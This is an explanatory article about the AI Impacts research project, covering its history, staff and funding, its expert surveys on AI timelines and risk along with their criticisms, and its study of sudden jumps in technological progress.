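# AI Impacts: its founders, staff, research and views on AI risk

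## Who founded, led and worked at AI Impacts

AI Impacts is a small research project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started the project in 2014. It tries to work out when machines might match human abilities and what would happen then. It is best known for its repeated surveys of AI researchers and its study of sudden jumps in the history of technology.

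Much of this work is AI forecasting, which means estimating when AI systems will be able to do particular things, how fast they will improve and how society will change as a result. *AI Researcher Katja Grace* (Kumar, 2016), a page from one of the project's first funders, describes human-level AI as AI that can do almost anything a human can do. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects.

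AI Impacts lists the questions it aims to answer on its About page. It asks how soon human-level AI will arrive, how fast progress will be around that point, and how much warning people will get. It also asks about the economic effects, the plausible technical routes, whether such AI will tend to pursue particular goals, and whether anyone can say anything meaningful about how present choices affect the long run. The intended readers are AI researchers, philanthropists and policymakers.

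### How it began

AI Impacts began as an experiment by Grace and Christiano in comparing philanthropic causes, using structured arguments and rounds of discussion to decide which deserved priority. According to the organization's undated careers page, they turned to AI risk when they realized how little anyone had researched or documented the considerations, even though many decisions depended on them, including their own. They also replaced the structured arguments, which had proved fragile, with a more forgiving "knowledge web".

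In practice, the web is a library of pages, each with a conclusion at the top and the reasoning below. Grace (2022) describes it in *Why work at AI Impacts?* as a set of trees. At the root of each is a large question that matters to decisions, such as how likely AI progress is to jump suddenly at around human level. One step down is the question of whether such jumps are common in technology generally. Further down, a researcher might check whether penicillin caused a jump in the figures for syphilis. The smaller questions are easier to answer but of little use alone. Grace admitted that many of the trees were very incomplete.

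Christiano has left, and the careers page lists him at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does technical research on AI safety. Grace has stayed throughout. Her background is in philosophy, economics and human ecology, and in 2016 she was a research associate at MIRI. In an October 2025 post on the AI Impacts blog, she says she has led four surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. TIME put her on its 2024 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. In the magazine's profile, *Katja Grace*, Pillay (2024) credits her with giving the public some sense of what AI researchers expect. Her own short biography, *Katja Grace*, still describes her first as a researcher on the future effects of AI and then as co-founder of the project.

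### Who worked there, and when

AI Impacts was very small in its first years. The 2015 grants paid for one part-time researcher until September 2016. Alongside their interview with Grace, *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn't a great guide*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) noted that AI Impacts was hiring for part-time and full-time posts by August 2018. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, Filan (2021) introduced her as the person who ran it. In March 2022 it had two full-time people, though as many as seven had worked there in one earlier summer.

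Stewart and Grace (2022) reported in December that AI Impacts had grown from two full-time staff to seven that year, choosing the new hires from more than 250 applicants. Six interns had also worked there between May and September. Rick Korzekwa became Director, in charge of running the organization. Grace became Lead Researcher but kept a veto over his decisions.

Korzekwa had a doctorate in experimental plasma physics and nonlinear optics, and Grace described him earlier that year as the one who did more of the empirical work while she did more philosophy. The five recruits had varied briefs:

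- Zach Stein-Perlman, a research analyst, worked with Grace on the 2022 survey and reviewed American public opinion polls about AI. By December Stein-Perlman was also studying forecasting methods and the narrow AI abilities that might matter most strategically.
- Harlan Stewart, a research assistant, worked with Stein-Perlman on what the best AI systems could and could not do, and was writing a case study of Alexander Fleming's attempts to warn the world about antibiotic resistance. Stewart also wrote most of the December update, and posted the project's quarterly newsletters in 2023.
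- Jeffrey Heninger, a research analyst whose hiring was still going through that December, had already analyzed records for the altitude people have reached, looking for sudden jumps. Heninger then took up cases in which people declined to pursue a technology despite apparent incentives to do so.
- Aysja Johnson, also a research analyst, surveyed the literature on the cognitive abilities of honeybees and then ants.
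- Elizabeth Santos ran operations and compiled a database of inducement prizes, which reward whoever first solves a stated problem.

The team later shrank. In October 2023 the AI Impacts wiki listed four full-time staff: Korzekwa, Stein-Perlman, Stewart and Heninger. At some other time, the careers page put the number of regular staff at three. By November 2026 the About page listed Grace as the only researcher, supported by Caitlin Elizondo and Jimmy Rintjema, a freelance contractor in Ontario. It listed all four of the 2023 staff as past contributors, so they left between those dates.

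Korzekwa went to FAR.AI, another AI safety research organization. Its staff page, *Rick Korzekwa*, describes him as a project manager who supports the group working on deception and helps with recruiting and grantmaking. The About page gives no later jobs for Stein-Perlman, Stewart or Heninger. It also lists Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo as past contributors. The listing in EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)* shows that Kokotajlo was posting about the project's work in 2020 and announced a workshop on its behalf in June 2021.

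AI Impacts published less as its staff shrank. It posted nothing new on its blog between December 2024 and the end of October 2025, when Grace answered questions about the survey's methods and wrote that results from the 2024 survey were "coming soon". AI Impacts has since published those results and announced them on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk.

### Money, and the tie to MIRI

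AI Impacts received its first two grants in the summer of 2015. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) thanked the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research center at Oxford, for $8,700, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, for $49,310. The Future of Life Institute grant came from a contest that distributed about $7 million from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy.

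Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have supplied most of the money since. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant page, *AI Impacts*, also lists several of its other awards to the project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises wealthy donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on which grants to make. The date of the survey grant in the table comes from *AI Impacts*, a grant record from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving.

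| Date | Funder | Sum | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Humanity Institute | $8,700 | Work until September 2015 |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $49,310 | One further year |
| December 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $32,000 | General support |
| June 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $100,000 | Two years |
| Late 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $70,000 | General support |
| First half of 2020 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $60,000 | $40,000 from Tallinn, $20,000 from Jed McCaleb |
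| November 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $50,000 | General support |
| First half of 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $303,000 | $221,000 from Tallinn, $82,000 from McCaleb |
| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $364,893 | General support |
| Second half of 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $546,000 | Tallinn |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $620,000 | Two years |
| August 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $345,000 | The expert survey |
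| Second half of 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $341,000 | $162,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $179,000 from Tallinn |
| 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $351,000 | $112,000 from Tallinn, $239,000 from Dustin Moskovitz |

These entries total about $1.7 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Smaller sums came from elsewhere, including $75,000 that the EA Forum page attributes to Effective Altruism Funds. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, was going to pay for the 2022 survey, which cost around $30,000, but the exchange collapsed and the grant never arrived.

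A seven-person team was expensive by the project's earlier standards. In December 2022 AI Impacts had about $662,000, which Stewart and Grace expected to last five to eight months. That implies spending of roughly $83,000 to $132,000 a month, and they were asking for another $395,000 to $895,000 to get through 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grants to AI Impacts in its 2024 or 2025 rounds, and a two-year grant made in 2023 would have run out by about 2025. So the staff shrank during a gap in funding, but we can't tell from the dates whether people left because money was short or funders held back because people were leaving. The 2026 grants would have supported the 2022 team for about four months at most, but they last much longer with one researcher.

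The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists MIRI as the receiving charity for all its grants to AI Impacts, and Open Philanthropy also paid its 2018 and 2020 grants through MIRI. The EA Forum page calls AI Impacts a nonprofit organization, while the project's own wiki says it "lives at" MIRI. In early 2022, AI Impacts had an office in San Francisco while Korzekwa worked from Berkeley, and Grace listed the lack of a steady shared office as one of the drawbacks of working there.

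### The case for understanding first

Grace wrote her 2022 essay to attract applicants and labeled it a personal view. It is still her fullest account of why anyone should do this work instead of trying to make AI safer directly. She divides the efforts against AI risk into intervening and "understanding the situation". Intervening includes technical safety research, which tries to build AI that will not cause a catastrophe, and AI governance, which tries to lower the risk through policy. Understanding the situation means finding out what will happen with AI and how it will affect society under different interventions.

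Both are necessary, but she guesses that, given how people already divide the work, one more person with general skills will probably add more by improving everybody's understanding than by joining the best available intervention. She goes back and forth on whether improving understanding is better or only almost as good.

She leans that way for several reasons. People who work on AI risk disagree about the basic scenario they want to prevent, and the usual explanations of how humanity might die out vary from person to person and year to year. She guesses that between ten and a hundred times as much labor goes into intervening as into understanding, though she has not measured it carefully. There was also plenty of work to do, since AI Impacts had listed about a hundred possible projects. Many scientists have studied climate change for decades, though she considers it less dangerous than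 AI and arguably easier to understand.

Her best argument is that the right plan depends on when powerful AI will arrive. If it is five years away, it makes sense to talk to the organizations likely to build it and to try to align systems much like the present ones. If it is twenty years away, there is time for slower basic research and for building a movement. If it is a hundred years away, she would put more into nearer technologies and into society's general ability to respond to risks. A year of one person's research could therefore redirect many years of other people's work. The labor ratio proves little by comparison, since a city employs far more firefighters than fire scientists and that alone doesn't mean it should hire more scientists.

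One objection is that the research may not change any decisions. Answers to questions like these tend to be wide ranges, and someone already committed to technical safety work may carry on in the same way whether the likeliest date is fifteen years off or thirty. Grace responds to a version of this objection by imagining that she is approaching an unknown danger down a dark corridor. Even if the right course is basically the same for dragons, cliffs and tar pits, she would still value some light highly, because the details of the fight or the climb will go better if she can see. In her view, counting the big decisions that might change misses much of the research's value, which lies in the many smaller choices people make while carrying out a plan.

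The analogy has some merit, but the person in the corridor holds both the lamp and the sword, while AI Impacts provides information for other people to act on, and they may not be paying attention. Grace does point out that influential people, including Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, were asking for help in assessing the situation. That is good evidence of demand, but weaker evidence that the answers changed what anyone did. A benefit that nobody can specify beforehand is also hard to check for afterwards, which is a difficulty for a project that has to ask for money every year or two.

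Nearly all of that money has come from people who already take AI risk seriously, which raises a different worry. Grace answers that the project aims to establish whether there is a risk, rather than to find the best way to persuade people of one. She adds that it would also be valuable to show that the danger is small, because many capable people could then move to real problems.

She also wanted the work to be quick. Her ideal question was one that a day's thought and a rough calculation could substantially clarify, with more detail only where needed. She called long projects "a failure mode, not a goal". By her own account, AI Impacts usually fell short of this ideal. The surveys, which had thousands of respondents and a $345,000 grant, are about as far from it as the project has gone.

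## How the surveys of AI researchers work and what they found

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), AI Impacts asks people who publish at leading AI venues when machines will reach various abilities and how good or bad the results will be. Grace has kept the questions nearly identical since 2016 so she can compare the rounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, describes the 2023 round in detail. A peer-reviewed version with the same title, published by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2025, adds the 2022 results.

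### Finding and asking the researchers

The team collected the names of about 21,800 authors who had published in six venues in 2022: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 messages bounced, and 2,778 (15%) of the remaining 18,459 people replied.

The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, because people who worry about AI might be more likely to answer a survey about risk. The team first tested whether payment raised the response rate by offering $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another, each a twentieth of the list. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 or a charity donation of the same amount. It also sent at least four reminders. The survey took about 16 minutes.

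The software gave each person a random selection of the questions, and often one of several versions of the same question. This let the team ask more questions overall and check for framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by how a question is asked. It also means that most results are based on answers from hundreds of people rather than all 2,778.

### From three answers to one date

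Two of the questions concern AI that surpasses people at everything. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both, respondents had to judge what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

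Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them get the fixed-probabilities version, and say how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get the fixed-years version, and say how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts then fits a gamma curve to each person's three points. This is a smooth curve that rises from 0 towards 100% over time, and two numbers determine its shape. If a respondent gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the computer picks the curve F with the smallest value of

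(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))².

The last step is to average the curves. The aggregate forecast for each year is the mean of the respondents' probabilities for that year, and the 50% date is the year when this mean reaches 50%.

Suppose three people give HLMI a 90%, 20% and 10% chance of arriving by 2050. The aggregate for 2050 is their average, 40%, which is double the middle answer because one respondent is so confident. In later years the effect can reverse. If the same people say 99%, 95% and 10% for 2100, the aggregate is only 68%, because one doubter lowers the average. The published date is therefore not the date a typical researcher would give.

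The table covers the three rounds reported in peer-reviewed papers. Its last column shows the median chance respondents gave of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome if HLMI is built.

| Round | Replies | Response rate | HLMI, 50% date | FAOL, 50% date | Median risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

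The 2016 sample size and response rate come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), by Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues. The 2025 journal paper gives the 2016 survey's FAOL date as 2136 instead of 2138. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Events between those rounds, including the launch of ChatGPT, are a more likely cause than the wider pool of researchers surveyed in 2023. The first two rounds covered only NeurIPS and ICML, but the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at those two conferences gave very similar answers to the full sample.

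### Two dates for nearly the same event

The HLMI and FAOL dates for 2023 are 69 years apart, which is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. The gap exceeded sixty years in all three rounds, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who got the FAOL question had first considered specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and may have thought harder about physical work. Some may also have pictured society adopting the machines, despite being instructed not to.

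The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is about five times as large as the 13-year drop in the HLMI date. People who quote only one date tend to choose the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked 20 articles that cited the preprint. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

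The two ways of asking for dates also produce different answers. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, while the fixed-years group gave the same chance within 34 years. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the team gives them equal weight.

Adamczewski's reanalysis summarizes the same 2023 answers differently. It pools HLMI and FAOL with equal weight and uses the median probability across respondents for each year instead of the mean. It also replaces the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three of a person's points. It estimates a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

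The new curves barely affect this result, although some of the old ones fitted badly. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, and the gamma curve turned that into 99.98%. Nearly all the change comes from pooling the questions and using the median. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement, and has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, so the 2073 date is not a correction of the 2047 one. Pooling stops people from picking whichever date they prefer, but it doesn't show which question respondents understood as intended.

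The reanalysis is more useful for showing how much researchers disagree. The middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. The preprint's charts showed a narrow band around the average, which a casual reader could mistake for agreement, but the band showed only how precisely the large sample estimated that average. Adamczewski also rewrote the analysis code, which had required running a set of notebooks in an undocumented order. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced that anyone can now use the new code.

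### What the researchers said about risk

All respondents had to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of HLMI, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). In 2023, the median probability given to the extremely bad outcome was 5%. The mean was 9%, down from 14% in 2022. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 58% gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

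Each person then got one of three more direct questions. The basic version was "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly ..." The second version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the end of the basic version.

| Version, 2023 | Replies | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
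|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. The answers are also inconsistent. The median probability of extinction from losing control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI in general, even though the first is only one way the second could happen. Different people answered each version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the inconsistency suggests that the figures are too rough to distinguish 5% from 10%.

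Respondents worried more about the spread of false information than about extinction. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for false information. 73% did so for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and the same share did for authoritarian rulers using AI to control people. The share who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. The median respondent thought there was a roughly even chance that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years.

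Researchers surveyed in 2023 were split on how fast AI should advance. Asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster. Opinion may have shifted since then. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. There is no evidence that AI Impacts ran that survey, so it should not be treated as another ESPAI round.

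### The critics, and Grace's replies

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined a 2023 invitation to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions come from the perspective of people who already expect AI to cause a disaster, and that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. Grace answered this and other criticisms in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She points out that half of respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw a mention of extinction.

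That is a fair answer to the criticism that the survey is all about doom. But asking directly about extinction may still raise people's estimates, and there are signs that it does. The mean was 9% when people divided 100% among five outcomes, and 14% to 19% when they answered the direct questions. If anything, the first figure should be the higher one, because that question assumes someone will build HLMI.

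The surveys could have non-response bias if the people who replied are more worried about AI than those who didn't. Grace points out that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. This is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts aren't raising the median, but it doesn't account for people like Dietterich who don't respond because they dislike the survey.

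In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part to explain why. Twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Grace suggests that such objectors might make up something like 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks even that is unlikely. If they did make up 10%, all of them put the extremely bad outcome below 5%, and the other non-respondents would answer as the respondents did, then about 53% of the people invited to the survey would still give it at least 5%. The median would therefore still be at least 5%. It would fall below 5% if objectors made up about 16% of non-respondents, and two out of twelve is 17%. Twelve people are far too few to settle the matter, but the median has less room for error than Grace's reply implies. The finding that many researchers are very worried is more secure. Even if objectors made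 up 16% of non-respondents, about a third of those invited would give the extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, compared with 38% of actual respondents.

The team also compared the backgrounds of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry replied at 61% of the overall rate, women at 66% and people in Asia at 84%. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner and gave higher extinction risks, so the lower response rate in Asia probably made the results slightly less alarming.

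Only a few hundred people answered certain extinction questions because those questions were randomly assigned to some of the respondents. Some critics wrongly concluded that the rest had refused to answer. In 2023, on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 95% of respondents finished the survey. Grace's reply to the critics is weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished and 149 people answered the basic extinction question.

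Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both care about AI risk, paid for the work. Grace says that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to paying respondents, in order to reduce bias. The team also registered its 2023 analysis in advance and published the anonymized data, which makes tampering with the results unlikely. But funders can still influence a field by supporting people who already want to ask about extinction.

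Respondents might also recognize the organizers, which could bias the results. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford, MIRI and AI Impacts, and got similar response rates, though she admits that this was not a careful experiment. The 2016 survey is stronger evidence against such bias, because the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was already 5% when few people had heard of AI Impacts.

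People who are unused to tiny probabilities may write 5% when they mean something far smaller. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about extinction from AI in two ways. One group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1-in-X". Its estimates were nearly a million times lower than the other group's.

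Grace replies that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million risk would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a slip, and that people who had thought more about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers. The medians support her on this last point: 9% for those who had thought a lot and 5% for those who had thought little. (One table in the preprint has 71% of the first group giving the extremely bad outcome more than 10%, which is hard to square with another table that puts their median at 5%.)

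Her argument about rounding assumes that people have a number in mind before they answer. They may not, and their answer may then depend on the format of the question. AI Impacts already assigns wordings at random in ESPAI, so it could test this by giving some respondents the "1-in-X" version.

Grace largely agrees with the critics about the distinction between extinction and disempowerment. The direct questions combine human extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment because she wanted to include anything that amounts to the end of humanity, so nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. She thinks the share may be low, since some respondents wrote in other dangers. The data therefore don't support news reports that present the result as a 5% chance of extinction.

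Other surveys have mostly found lower numbers. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019 using the same five outcomes, and found a median probability of 2% for the "extremely bad" outcome. Karger's group found medians of 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, but it asked only about extinction by 2100.

A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Karanam reports the team's conclusion that these researchers were not especially worried about an existential threat. Grace notes that only 4% of those contacted responded and that the team did not report any effort to measure non-response bias. The survey is therefore weak evidence against ESPAI's findings, but ESPAI's 5% still looks like the high end of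 what broad groups of researchers say.

### How the forecasts have held up

In 2023 Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to do 39 specific tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year. The aggregate forecast gave most of the tasks an even chance within ten years. These were the six exceptions:

| Task | 50% date |
|---|---|
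| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 2035 |
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 2042 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 |

AI completed the last task 24 years earlier than forecast. The survey question gave the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous math problems, as examples. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. By early December, an OpenAI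 model had also disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar (December 2026).

Respondents gave even odds of this happening by 2050, which left some chance of an earlier date, so one early arrival doesn't refute their forecast. But they had also expected this task to come last of the 39. In their 2025 paper, Grace and colleagues noted that AI had trailed people in competition mathematics and that respondents expected the pattern to continue, but mathematics turned out to be one of the areas where AI advanced fastest.

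The other research tasks are harder to judge. The theorem question also required AI to come up with the theorems, whereas the famous results of 2026 settled questions that people had already posed. In machine learning, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. A full paper takes far longer, but the forecast of 2042 now looks too late.

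The broad forecasts have barely been tested. Respondents in the 2016 round gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It did not arrive, which is the usual outcome for a 10% forecast. Respondents in the 2023 round gave it a 10% chance by 2027.

For the more recent *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Those dates are close to ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI, but the panel's milestone was easier because HLMI includes physical work. The panel was therefore more cautious than ESPAI's respondents were about HLMI, though much less cautious than they were about FAOL, for which the forecast was 2116. The panel answered in April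 and May, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

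## What the project learned from the history of technology

If AI improves gradually, people will meet each new danger in a weaker form first and have some time to prepare. A sudden leap would give them much less warning. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts adds that a large leap could hand one group a decisive advantage over everyone else. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means roughly human-level AI.)

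People who work on AI risk had argued for years about whether to expect such a leap. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace called the debate disappointing because it had changed so few minds. To advance the debate, AI Impacts began studying in 2015 how often other technologies had leapt ahead. It published its main results in April 2020, with Grace, Korzekwa, Bergal and Kokotajlo as the primary authors.

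### Measuring jumps in years

AI Impacts calls these jumps discontinuities and sizes each one by the years of earlier progress it equals. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the team worked:

1. Collect candidates. The team gathered about ninety suggestions through Facebook, Quora, personal contacts and a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs.
2. Choose a measure that has a historical record. For the cotton gin, this could be the weight of cotton one person can clean in a day, or the cost of cleaning it.
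3. Work out the earlier rate of progress. The researchers judged whether the record so far looked more like a straight line or an exponential curve, and took the average rate over the relevant period.
4. Divide the new gain by that yearly rate, then subtract the years that actually passed.

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new device now reaches 800. On that trend, the record would be 610 today, so the device is 190 units ahead. At 2 units a year, that is a discontinuity of 95 years.

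A discontinuity of more than ten years counts as moderate, and one of more than a hundred years as large. A researcher also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear break from an established trend rather than a high point in a noisy or patchy record.

### Ten large jumps

Grace (2020) reported in *Discontinuous progress in history* that ten events caused large, robust discontinuities in the 38 trends the team examined, and five more caused moderate, robust ones. Another 48 events departed from trends that were too unclear for the jumps to be very surprising. Most of the discontinuity sizes in the table come from AI Impacts (2015), the project's main page, which the team last updated in 2021.

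| Event | Date | Measure | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 100 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
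| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) reports that the record span for a suspension bridge grew by an average of 3.8 meters a year between 1826 and 1929. The George Washington Bridge then beat the record by more than 500 meters.

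Nuclear weapons caused the largest jump. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful, which is one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That took another eleven doublings, or about 5,500 years of progress at the earlier rate, using these rounded figures. In *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, AI Impacts used fuller data and put the jump at about 7,000 years. It still got more than 3,000 when it drew the earlier trend differently.

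AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including development. TNT cost about $10,000 a ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

Superconductors are materials that carry electricity with no resistance when they are cold enough. In 1986 the highest temperature at which any known material did this was 35 kelvin, and the record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, reached 93 kelvin. At the old rate, that gain of 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years. It took one, which put the discovery about 140 years ahead of the earlier trend. Progress was also faster after the discovery. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* also gives the rate from then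 on as 5.7 kelvin a year, at which the same gain would have taken only about ten years.

### What the jumps had in common

Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If the pattern holds, a sudden jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress immediately afterwards.

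Jumps were also more common in qualities that were not the main point of a technology. Trends in product features, such as a ship's size or a gun's rate of fire, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. The six trends that tracked a product's main performance had no large discontinuities. One jump in ship size came from the Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. As far as Grace could tell, it existed because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea, and it lost money for years.

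Four of the ten large jumps involved crossing the Atlantic, and Grace's explanation for two of them is the most useful part of the study for thinking about AI. Planes got faster year by year after 1903, but they didn't affect the transatlantic speed record until 1919, when one could finally fly that far. It was about four times as fast as the best liner, so years of gradual progress appeared in the record as a single jump. The missile caused a similar jump in the record for military payloads in 1957, and Grace thinks that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted it. By analogy, an AI system might improve steadily at the separate parts of a job and then suddenly become able to do the whole job. This would surprise people who tracked only finished jobs, but they might have seen it coming if they had tracked the parts.

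### Whether the past is a guide to AI

The team chose trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how often ordinary technologies jump. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity. On average, each trend had one per thousand years, or about a 2% chance over twenty years.

That 2% is an unreliable upper bound for AI, because some of the records include centuries in which little happened, which lowers the yearly rate. Most of the discontinuities came after 1800, which Grace suspects is partly because records are better for that period. She found no obvious increase in their frequency since then.

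The results also depend on the choice of measure and curve. The size of Royal Navy ships, which the team used as a stand-in for all ships, fits a curve that steepens over time. Measured against that curve, the Great Eastern was 11 or 13 years ahead instead of 400.

In the comments on Korzekwa's *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one reader argued that anyone who can pick the measure and the time window can make any history look smooth or abrupt. The reader thought physics would have been a better guide to the atomic bomb than the trend in the power of older explosives. Korzekwa replied that he was describing what usually happens, not claiming a law. He thought nuclear weapons were an exception because the materials were so scarce and expensive that the scientists had to make a useful weapon at the first attempt, instead of starting with a poor one.

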